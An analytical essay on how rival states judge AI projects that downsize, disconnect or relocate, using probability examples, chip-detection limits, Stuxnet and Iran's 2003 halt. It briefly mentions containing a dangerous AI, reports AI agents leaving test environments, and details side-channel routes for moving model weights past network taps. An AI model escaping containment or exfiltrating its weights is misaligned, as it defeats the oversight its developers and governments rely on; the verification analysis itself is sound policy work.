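Arnold worries that spies could raise false alarms or miss real threats. In one hypothetical case, American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. China is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service, but the United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

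In the threshold model, attacking a threatening owner saves the rival an expected 60, while attacking a harmless one wastes 20. So the rival will attack if it expects fewer than three false alarms for every real threat.

### How good the spying has to be

The pessimistic argument requires the rival's spies to be good enough to notice that the owner has cut back or moved a project, or to expose concealment, but not good enough to show that nothing else is hidden. If spying revealed everything, the rival would see that a reduction was honest and believe it. With almost no intelligence, the rival might never learn that anything had changed.

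The width of that range depends on how suspicious the rival already is. The table shows how far three beliefs from the worked example fall when the rival looks for a hidden site and finds none. The figures assume that every threatening owner has a hidden site, that no harmless owner does, and that the search never raises a false alarm. The rival attacks if its belief stays above 0.25.

| Belief before the search | If the search had a 10% chance of finding a hidden site | If it had a 50% chance | If it had a 90% chance |
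|---|---|---|---|
| 0.278 (owner took the partial measure) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.42 (owner refused a shutdown, then took the partial measure) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.945 (rival was nearly certain from the start) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

As with catching a reversal, the search needs about a 14% chance of success to prevent an attack in the top row, about 55% in the middle row and 98% in the bottom row. The pessimist therefore has a strong case when the rival is already convinced, but even rather poor spying can confirm enough to prevent an attack by a rival just above its threshold.

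A spy agency can be good at exposing concealment but bad at ruling it out, because a single sighting proves that a hidden site exists, whereas ruling one out means looking everywhere it could be. Suppose an agency recognizes 95% of the secret sites in the places it watches, but watches only a tenth of the places where one could be. Its discoveries will be reliable, yet it has less than a 10% chance of finding any particular site. The middle condition is therefore most likely to hold when a dangerous project could fit in many places, such as ordinary commercial data centers, and the rival has no source senior enough to know about all of them.

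Harmless owners also have secrets, and these produce false alarms. In the worked example, 970 owners accepted the partial measure, 270 of them threatening. Suppose a search correctly flags half of the threatening owners but also flags 30% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they are hiding work from commercial competitors. It flags 135 threatening owners and 210 harmless ones. The rival's belief that a flagged owner is threatening rises to 0.39, so it attacks, and three in five of its targets are harmless. The search still spares the other 490 harmless owners, whom the rival would otherwise have attacked, because its belief that an unflagged owner is threatening is only 0.22.

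Deception makes a clean search less convincing. Arnold expects that a state might spread false information to make its AI program look less advanced than it is. If threatening owners became good enough at this to cut the chance of discovery from 50% to 10%, the belief in the top row of the table would be 0.26 instead of 0.16, and the rival would attack. This would also hurt an honest owner, because its true account of a smaller project would sound the same as the lie. Even simple tricks can work for a time. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his startup, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google so that he would appear to be at the office.

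Some defenses against theft could mislead a rival by accident. The three US agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers to customers they suspect of distillation. A foreign government querying the same models to assess their capabilities could then misjudge them.

Stronger security could push spying further into the middle range. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted requirements for level 5, including computers with no outside connections, rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, and close vetting and monitoring of staff. They aim to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029, but are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. A rival could still see the building and estimate its power supply, but would find it much harder to learn what was happening inside.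 The standard is meant mainly for labs approaching fully automated AI research, which is also where Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line for sabotage, so owners would be hiding their work when rivals most wanted to see it.

For now, the middle condition probably fits a Chinese owner better than an American one. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate, because security at Western labs is lax and China's government faces fewer constraints on domestic counterintelligence. That would make a Chinese cutback harder for Washington to confirm, although leading Chinese firms release many of their models openly, which gives outsiders some view of their progress. If Harris and Harris are even roughly right about how deeply China has penetrated American labs, Beijing would have a fair chance of noticing an honest American cutback and believing it.

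An American owner could try to keep that advantage by tolerating some spying. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War. But a source senior enough to tell Beijing that there was no second project could probably also explain the lab's best algorithms in ten minutes.

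## Reducing the project's scale

An owner that does not want to leave its labs open to foreign spies can try to make the project less alarming, most simply by running it on fewer chips. The rival then has to judge how much this would delay the capability it fears and whether the owner has kept more chips than it admits. A deep cut causes a longer delay, but it can also mean the rival has to search for much smaller sites.

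### What a tenfold cut takes away

The largest AI training runs have probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit of AI computing power, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s can do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

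Suppose a run takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips. If the owner scraps nine in ten of them, the same run takes about 289 days on the remaining 10,000. The owner has given up billions of dollars' worth of hardware but can still do everything it could before, with this run finishing about 260 days later.

The run may take even less than 289 days on the small cluster. Most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, according to *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI tracks data centers. An H100 can do almost twice as many operations a second at that precision, so the run would take about 15 days on the full cluster and 146 on the small one.

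On the other hand, the capability a rival fears might need far more than 10^26 operations. Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take. A run of 10^27 would occupy the full cluster for 289 days and the small one for nearly eight years. That delay would be very reassuring if training methods were not improving.

### How fast better algorithms undo the cut

Better algorithms and training data can make up for having fewer chips. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, 10,000 chips could do what 100,000 do today.

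Estimates of how long that takes vary a lot. The Safety Report cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving by a factor of roughly two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about six. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is ten. The fastest rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data.

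| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time until 10,000 chips can do what 100,000 do now |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | About 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 | 12 months, with a range of 7 to 40 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

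All of these numbers are uncertain. Ho admits that researchers often don't know how much computing went into a model, and that if one critic is right, the growth rate in Ho's earlier paper could be up to nine times too high. MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that someone already has, so it may not apply to one that nobody has reached.

Steady progress also limits how long a cut can delay a project. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year and the owner can use the improvements. For a run of 10^27 operations, the owner of the small cluster would do best to wait about 15 months for better methods and then train for about five, finishing in 20 months, compared with eight for the full cluster. The delay falls from seven years to one, and would be the same if the capability needed 10^28 operations or 10^30. If efficiency improved only threefold a year,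 the same cut would cause a delay of about 25 months.

The main reason to hope for more from downsizing is that some improvements may work well only on big clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations that help more in larger runs could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023. In one of its comparisons, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in tiny runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A downsized project would miss some of these gains. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, while its conclusions extend to runs of 10^23. Ho also points out that models have lately improved without much growth in training compute. That is probably due to better data, which a small project can use too.

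*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also gives computing a large role. In its model, halving the growth of computing would halve the growth in the length of task that an AI system can complete. That result applies when the whole field slows down; if only one owner cuts back, it can still copy what everyone else discovers.

Scaling a project down removes much less of its capability if the owner has already trained a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and Barnett doubts that any state could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Fewer chips would still limit how many copies the owner could run at once. That matters if the rival's red line is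 the huge fleet of AI researchers that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but much less if the rival fears what a few copies could do.

### Breakout time

Nuclear analysts use "breakout time" for the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. There is no agreed way to measure the AI equivalent, which is the time the owner of a scaled-down project would need to reach the capability rivals fear. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include among their open research questions how long an actor would need to reach a given capability from different starting points.

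A rival should base its estimate of the training time on the owner's fastest route. In the example, the owner could finish training in 289 days on the chips it kept. But if the other 90,000 are in a warehouse and technicians could reinstall them within 30 days, the owner could start on the small cluster, switch to the full one and finish in about 56 days.

Tom Davidson raises a similar problem with Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to jointly control AI chips. *Additional research for Plan A* describes his worry about "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that the rules keep away from dangerous research but that the owners could quickly redirect if the rules collapsed.

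Restoring capacity takes longer if the owner also removes the power supply and cooling. The sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. Those sites are several times larger than the one in the example, so the example site might be quicker to rebuild.

A longer breakout time gives the rival a better chance of noticing a breakout and stopping it. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance each month of noticing that the owner is breaking out, and then needs a month to stop it. Its chance of acting in time is about 59% if breakout takes 289 days, 33% if it takes 146 days, and 8% if it takes 56 days. In the earlier example, a rival whose belief in the threat was 0.278 needed a 14% chance of acting in time to make waiting worthwhile, and one whose belief was 0.42 needed about 55%.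 Both rivals would therefore wait if the cut took 289 days to overcome, but neither would if the chips were left in a warehouse.

This is the strongest argument for downsizing, since it doesn't require the rival to trust the owner. But the delay shrinks over time. After a year of tenfold progress, the 289-day run takes 29 days, which is too short for the rival to react. A rival that expects this may attack while the delay still lasts. To keep breakout time constant, the owner would have to keep cutting chips, from 10,000 to 1,000 after one year and 100 after two.

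### Why a smaller project is harder to check

Large data centers are easy to find. Epoch AI locates them through news reports, building permits and satellite photographs, looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its analysts then count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much power the site can use. They calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for a Google site in Omaha with seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI's catalog began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46%, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should be able to do better.

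These methods, however, measure the building and its equipment rather than the chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes an objection by two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, that photographs reveal little about the number or type of chips or the power they use. The paper argues that images can still confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. That is enough to track growth, but the missing information about chips makes it hard to confirm a cut. An owner could remove 90,000 chips and leave the cooling units in place, and satellite images would show little change.

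The removed chips also have to be housed elsewhere, and 90,000 of them would fill nine sites of 10,000 each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts. A site with 10,000 needs only 10 to 15 megawatts, which is close to the limit of what outsiders can reliably find.

That limit comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which divides the policing of AI chips into monitoring the known ones, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. Monitoring and tracking still work when small numbers of chips become dangerous, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips gets much harder. The table gives the paper's description of what an outsider would have to spot. An H100-equivalent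 is the computing power of one H100.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks or draws power like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on so small a building | Several hundred other data centers, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
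| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Millions of commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets sharply worse below that. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

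They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that they have not examined deliberate concealment closely or modeled how the United States and China would check on each other. They tentatively think a state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The owner in the example would have to convince its rival that no such site exists.

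Counting chips can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would limit the largest hidden cluster to about a million chips, which is still ten times the size of the original project in the example. A rival could also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in.

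Chip counts are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected an error that had inflated the total for its "other owners" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Even if a Chinese owner really scrapped 90,000 declared chips, Washington would still wonder whether China had several times as many undeclared ones.

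Power records are of limited help because an owner can generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity to run 100,000 H100s.

An owner might also spread one training run over many small sites, which Barnett regards as one of the main ways to get around a limit on cluster size. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic, arguing that combining several detection methods would make such an operation very hard to keep secret. But it assumes an international agreement backed by monitoring, and a rival that relies on spying alone would have fewer methods to combine.

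Downsizing rests on the hope that a small project will be a slow one. The AI Futures Project reasons similarly about secret projects in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It estimates that under Plan A the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But such a project would be small only relative to the rest of the world. The group's middle estimate for a secret Chinese project, before allowing for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could finish a run of 10^26 operations in two days. The decade-long estimate depends on the feared capability needing vastly more computation than that, and on the plan's strict limits on new algorithms. Those limits would be missing if an owner simply shrank its project while everyone else raced ahead.

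Deterrence by sabotage requires states to be able to see one another's projects. Barnett and Scher think they probably can now, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips. If better algorithms let projects shrink, states could no longer count on seeing them, even if every owner had cut back in good faith.

### Iran's halt in 2003

Iran made a real cut that its rivals still disagree about. Until 2003 it ran a structured program, the AMAD Plan, to design a nuclear warhead. An exile group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, American forces invaded neighboring Iraq the following March, and late in 2003 Iran's leaders ordered AMAD to stop. Staff stayed on to record what they had learned. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that some of the work had later resumed under other organizations, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh,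 the physicist who had led AMAD.

American intelligence agencies read this as a halt. Their 2007 National Intelligence Estimate expressed high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons program in fall 2003 and moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. A footnote defined the program as weapons design and secret uranium work, excluding Iran's declared enrichment. The agencies also judged that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

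Within days, Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had probably stopped for a time, but said it had apparently resumed since. In 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse, and argued that Iran had broken up the program to preserve it.

The IAEA's final assessment, in 2015, lies between the two. The agency found a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, some activities afterwards, and no credible sign of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills.

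These accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The Americans asked whether Iran was running a program to build a bomb, and the Israelis asked whether it had kept what it would need to build one. Downsizing a project raises both questions, and the owner may be able to reassure rivals only on the first.

The halt partly reassured the United States. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the 2007 estimate had tied his hands on military action. But the halt did not end the sabotage. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the computer worm that later wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, to the United States and Israel. In 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in an attack widely attributed to Israel.

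The reassurance did not last, partly because Iran's lasting cuts were to its weapons work and not to uranium enrichment, the slow step in building a bomb. Enrichment resumed and grew, some of it underground, while the weapons work stayed small or stopped. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel attacked that June, and the United States joined in.

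If the owner of an AI project scrapped its chips, they would be slow to replace. But the owner would still have the researchers and their algorithms, which are as easy to hide as Iran's weapons designers were.

### Making a cut count, and signs that it has not

A cut has the best chance of reassuring a rival if outsiders can see it and the owner would need a long time to undo it. For a data center, that means removing the cooling plant and substation along with the chips, since satellites can see the plant and substation and the owner would have to rebuild them in the open. The owner also has to account for the chips it removed. It would do better to keep the remaining chips at one conspicuous site than to scatter them among ordinary buildings, even though a single site is easier to bomb. It is harder to say how deep the cut should be. Halving the example's cluster would leave a site of about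 75 megawatts that anyone could watch, but would lengthen the training run only from 29 days to 58.

The owner won't know the rival's estimate of its breakout time, so it has to watch how the rival behaves. Several things should worry it:

- The rival stops asking about the site that shrank and starts asking about missing chips, former staff or other buildings. It has probably accepted that the cut happened and now suspects that the project went elsewhere.
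- Its officials describe the cut as dispersal or concealment. The measure is then raising the rival's belief in the threat.
- Its agencies disagree publicly about whether the project has stopped, as American and Israeli officials did over Iran. The owner may have reassured the analysts who define the project narrowly and nobody else.
- Sabotage continues at the old rate, or the rival goes on rehearsing strikes. More spying is an ambiguous sign, because a rival that has decided to wait also needs to watch more closely.
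- The rival starts to talk about a deadline. It may have worked out when better algorithms will cancel the cut and be planning to act before then.
- Someone publishes a way to train comparable models with a tenth of the computing. Nothing at the site has changed, but the owner is back where it started.

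## Cutting the project's network links

An owner that wants to keep its chips might offer to disconnect them instead. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. People can still carry data across it, typically on a USB drive (TechTarget, *air gap (air gapping)*). The definition is also open to some dispute. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) replies to a colleague who wanted to add "or wirelessly" to a standard definition that mentioned only physical connections. Without those words, a computer with a radio link might have counted as air-gapped.

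An owner may cut a project's network links to keep a dangerous AI from escaping, to keep out thieves and saboteurs, or to limit what the project can do by stopping its computers from working with computers elsewhere. Isolation for the last purpose does the most to reassure a rival that fears the owner, but an air gap built for either of the other purposes can look much the same from outside.

### What stays in place behind an air gap

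Containing an AI by cutting its network links also protects a rival that worries the AI might act on its own. But in most of these scenarios, the rival fears what the owner will do with an AI that works as intended. Cutting the links leaves the owner with its chips, model and staff, and doesn't lengthen the 29-day training run from the last section.

Even intelligence recursion could continue inside a data center cut off from outside networks. The AI researchers could exchange results over its internal network, and staff could bring in new data on drives. The project would lose some convenience, along with any customers it served from the same machines.

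A rival also has reason to doubt that the air gap will contain the AI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which AI agents left their test environments. If leading developers can misjudge their own containment, a foreign government will not trust a project owner's assurance that the air gap will hold.

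An air gap is also about the easiest partial measure to undo. Reconnecting a fiber cable may take minutes, and satellites can't detect whether it is carrying data.

### How isolation can alarm a rival

MAIM relies on rivals being able to observe a project and disable it, and an air gap makes both harder. According to Barnett and Scher, deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. An owner that isolates its project to stop theft may make it too secure for those states to monitor or sabotage.

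Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep AI projects vulnerable to attack. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. They also want states to be able to disable AI projects by cyberattack so that they don't have to resort to missiles. If an air gap blocks the cyberattack, rivals could still use missiles.

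The worked example shows how an air gap could provoke an open strike. A rival that put the probability of a threat at 0.30 would choose covert sabotage, with an expected loss of 25, over an open strike (26) or doing nothing (30). If an air gap cut the chance that sabotage succeeds from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected loss from sabotage would rise to 31, and the rival would launch the strike instead. If the rival had put the probability of a threat at only 0.20, the same air gap would have helped the owner, because the rival would have switched from sabotage to doing nothing.

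Disconnecting a project may also change the rival's belief about whether its owner is threatening. A threatening owner gains protection from an air gap, while a harmless company that sells access to its models could lose its business. Suppose all 300 threatening owners in the example disconnect, but only half of the 700 harmless ones do. The rival's estimate of the probability that a disconnected owner is threatening rises from 0.30 to 0.46. A company could avoid most of the loss by disconnecting only the computers it uses for research. If every owner did that, the rival would learn nothing.

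This alarm has limits because an air gap blocks only some kinds of sabotage. Barnett and Scher list several ways to attack a project, including poisoning training data on the internet, interfering with a data center's power supply, disrupting chip manufacturing and bombing the site. Poisoned data could still get in if staff copied it onto a drive, and the other methods don't depend on the project's network connection.

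### Stuxnet at Natanz

The attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is the best-known case of a determined state getting past an air gap. The computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges had no internet connection, but the Stuxnet worm reached them. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, describes Stuxnet as the centerpiece of a covert American campaign code-named Olympic Games.

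*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the operation from the worm's code and from what outsiders could learn about the plant. The attackers had to put the first version directly onto a machine, most likely a laptop that engineers used to program the plant's controllers, or pass it along on a USB stick. A later version could copy itself between computers. Langner thinks the attackers may have needed this because they had lost access to the right people's machines. In either case, the plant depended on people who carried equipment and files across the air gap as part of their jobs.

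The first version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, so that operators saw nothing wrong. The second version ran the rotors for 15 minutes at 84,600 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 63,000, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out, because sudden destruction would have exposed the operation.

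It is much less clear how much damage they did. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) write that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner cautions that nobody outside knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause.

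An owner could therefore truthfully say that its computers have no outside connection and still be wrong that nobody can reach them. Langner thinks people who responded to Stuxnet by stressing air gaps misunderstood the attack. The threat may also be inside already. Harris and Harris warn that an American superintelligence project built with today's supply chains could have Chinese sabotage devices embedded deep in its data centers. Disconnecting the data centers would not remove the devices, though it might make them harder to control from outside.

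Stuxnet should give a rival only modest confidence that it could sabotage an isolated AI project. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, down to how individual valves worked. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the pressure attack useless, and AI developers probably change their software far more often than Iran rearranged its centrifuges. A rival that is going to wait also needs to be able to stop a particular training run on demand, and a slow attack that causes months of unexplained failures is a poor substitute for that.

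Langner mentions that because the later version of the worm spread by itself, it could also have been used to reach secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know existed. Similarly, a rival that has lost its network access to a declared AI project may also have lost a way of finding undeclared ones.

### Isolation as a limit that a rival could check

Isolation is most promising when the rival can measure it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines whether states that distrust each other could agree to control the data entering and leaving a data center. The owner would keep its own chips. The rival would send inspectors and install network taps, devices that intercept traffic on the fiber links. Ordinary traffic could continue, but only through the taps.

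For this to work, the owner must not be able to send much data around the taps. Hidden equipment could in principle signal by radio or sound, or through power lines and cooling water. Blocking every such leak completely would be very expensive, so MIRI proposes to tolerate a few kilobits per second. The physics comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the most data a channel can carry per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Metal enclosures and filters weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. The rival controls the jammers, so its sensors can subtract the noise and detect any signal underneath. To limit a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second, the noise would have to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the hidden signal.

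MIRI's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. Sending them out of the building at 5,000 bits per second would take about three and a half years.

The owner might be able to shorten that time by compressing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a model could shrink to about one bit per parameter, which would cut the time to 162 days. MIRI's example design puts an enclosure around each group of eight server racks, so a rival worried about the model leaving would also need a tight limit on the whole building. If a data center had 100 groups and each leaked 5 kilobits per second by a separate route, together they could send out the uncompressed model in 13 days.

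### Stopping computers from working together

A limit on data transfer also stops a developer from secretly pooling computers in different places to train one model. During training, groups of chips work on different data and must keep combining their results. In the same study, Scher and Thiergart calculate that to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each group of 128 chips would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second. The same group needs only about 85 kilobytes a second to answer users' questions, because little more than text goes in and out.

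Newer methods let groups combine their work less often and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold saving, which cuts the training traffic to 13 megabytes a second. They suggest an illustrative limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which is enough for answering questions but about 100 times too slow for training. The table compares this limit with MIRI's much tighter limit on leaks.

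| Data rate | Time for the 70-billion-parameter model to leave | Time for one group to send a compressed update for the 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second (a normal link inside a data center) | 1.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 6.5 days | 18 hours |
| 5 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | 150 days |

The groups would need to send such an update about every ten minutes to train at full speed. A link of one megabit per second would therefore hinder pooled training, but a thief could still use it to steal the smaller model in a week.

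The limit would also let a rival that suspects the owner of having a secret site at least be confident that the declared data center was not supplying that site with computing power or quickly sending it a finished model over a hidden link. That confidence would depend on guards at the door too, since a person could carry the model out on a portable drive. The limit would not keep ideas from getting out, because at 5 kilobits per second someone could send the plain text of a 6,000-word research paper in about a minute.

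### What goes on inside

A rival can learn almost nothing about the work inside from a limit at the outer wall, and the owner could still complete the 29-day run there. If traffic in and out of each group of 128 chips were instead limited to one megabit per second, the groups could no longer train together efficiently. With the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart aim for, the run would take about eight years. This is a much more attractive offer to the owner than scrapping nine-tenths of its chips, because it could keep them all and go on serving customers.

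Inspectors could check such a limit with cameras and visits, without seeing the owner's code, data or model. But the limit would need exceptions, because loading the Llama model through a one-megabit link would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a faster connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. The rival would have to watch those openings closely.

Changes in training methods could also weaken the limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might come to use most of their computing power to have models generate training material, which needs little communication between groups. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts, is already a step in that direction.

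More seriously, the owner could quickly end the arrangement by restoring the links. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Cameras would warn the rival immediately, and the owner would still have nearly all of its training left to do. In the example, a rival would have time to stop the 29-day run if it could respond within three weeks, but not if it needed a month.

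MIRI assumes an owner that wants to cheat without getting caught, since a single discovery would end the deception. This assumption fits an owner with a lot to lose from exposure, but not one prepared to expel the inspectors and race to finish the project.

MIRI estimates that the added equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, at most about half a percent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would be extra, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. If one rack in ten held a hidden device and inspectors never missed one in a rack they dismantled, taking apart ten racks at random would give them a 65% chance of finding at least one device. The cost estimate comes from a three-week research project, and nobody should rely on the design until specialists have built a prototype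 and tried to defeat it.

To learn what the chips are doing, the rival would need to check the traffic as well as limit it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from June 2026, proposes taps that send the rival only digital fingerprints of the traffic. The rival could later pick some fingerprints at random and require the owner to run the matching data through an automated check inside the owner's building. This could expose undeclared training without revealing trade secrets, but an owner who accepts it has agreed to something close to full inspection. The draft does not cover data centers that the rival does not know about, because its author considers finding them more a political than a technical problem.

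## Moving the project, secretly or openly

A rival with inspectors and network taps at a declared data center still has to worry about data centers it has not found. An owner that secretly moves its project adds to that worry, even if it only wants to get out of the rival's range. The owner may avoid an attack if the rival never finds the new site, but if the rival does find it, the owner has to explain what the site is for and why it kept the move secret.

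### What a discovered move tells the rival

In the worked example, the rival faces 1,000 owners, 300 of them threatening, and attacks when its belief that an owner is threatening exceeds 0.25. Suppose 60% of threatening owners would move their projects in secret, but only 10% of harmless owners would. Then 180 threatening owners and 70 harmless ones move. If the rival discovers a move, it should raise its belief that the owner is threatening from 0.30 to 0.72, since 180 of the 250 owners who move are threatening.

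The owner would find this hard to repair. Suppose that owners caught moving accept later demands at the same rates as before. Scrapping some chips would lower the rival's belief only to 0.70. Under the earlier assumptions about searches, a search that then found no further sites would prevent an attack only if it had an 87% chance of finding any that existed, compared with 14% for an owner that had scrapped some chips and never moved. Even a full shutdown would leave the belief at 0.20, about five times as high as for an owner that had shut down without moving first.

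A harmless owner is worse off moving secretly. If the rival discovers half of all secret moves, it exposes many of the threatening owners. The probability it assigns to any uncaught owner being threatening therefore falls to 0.24, and it leaves those owners alone. A harmless owner would be safe if it stayed where it was, but moving gives it an even chance of being discovered and attacked.

The new site may also be harder to destroy, which can offset the rival's increased suspicion. At a belief of 0.72, the rival would hold back if the move had cut an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to less than about 0.28. Had the belief stayed at 0.30, a cut to just under 0.67 would have been enough. An owner caught hiding therefore needs a much better protected site than one that moved without raising suspicion.

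### Fear of attack

A harmless owner might move its project in secret simply because the rival has threatened to bomb it. If such threats lead many harmless owners to move secretly, discovering a move should alarm the rival less. In the table, the share of threatening owners that would move stays at 60%.

| Harmless owners that would move in secret | Rival's belief after discovering a move |
|---|---|
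| 10% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.24 |

When fear makes harmless owners just as likely to move as threatening ones, discovering the move leaves the rival's belief at 0.30, which is still high enough for an attack. The rival holds back only in the last row, where harmless owners move more often than threatening ones. But it is hard to see why they would, since threatening owners have at least as much to fear.

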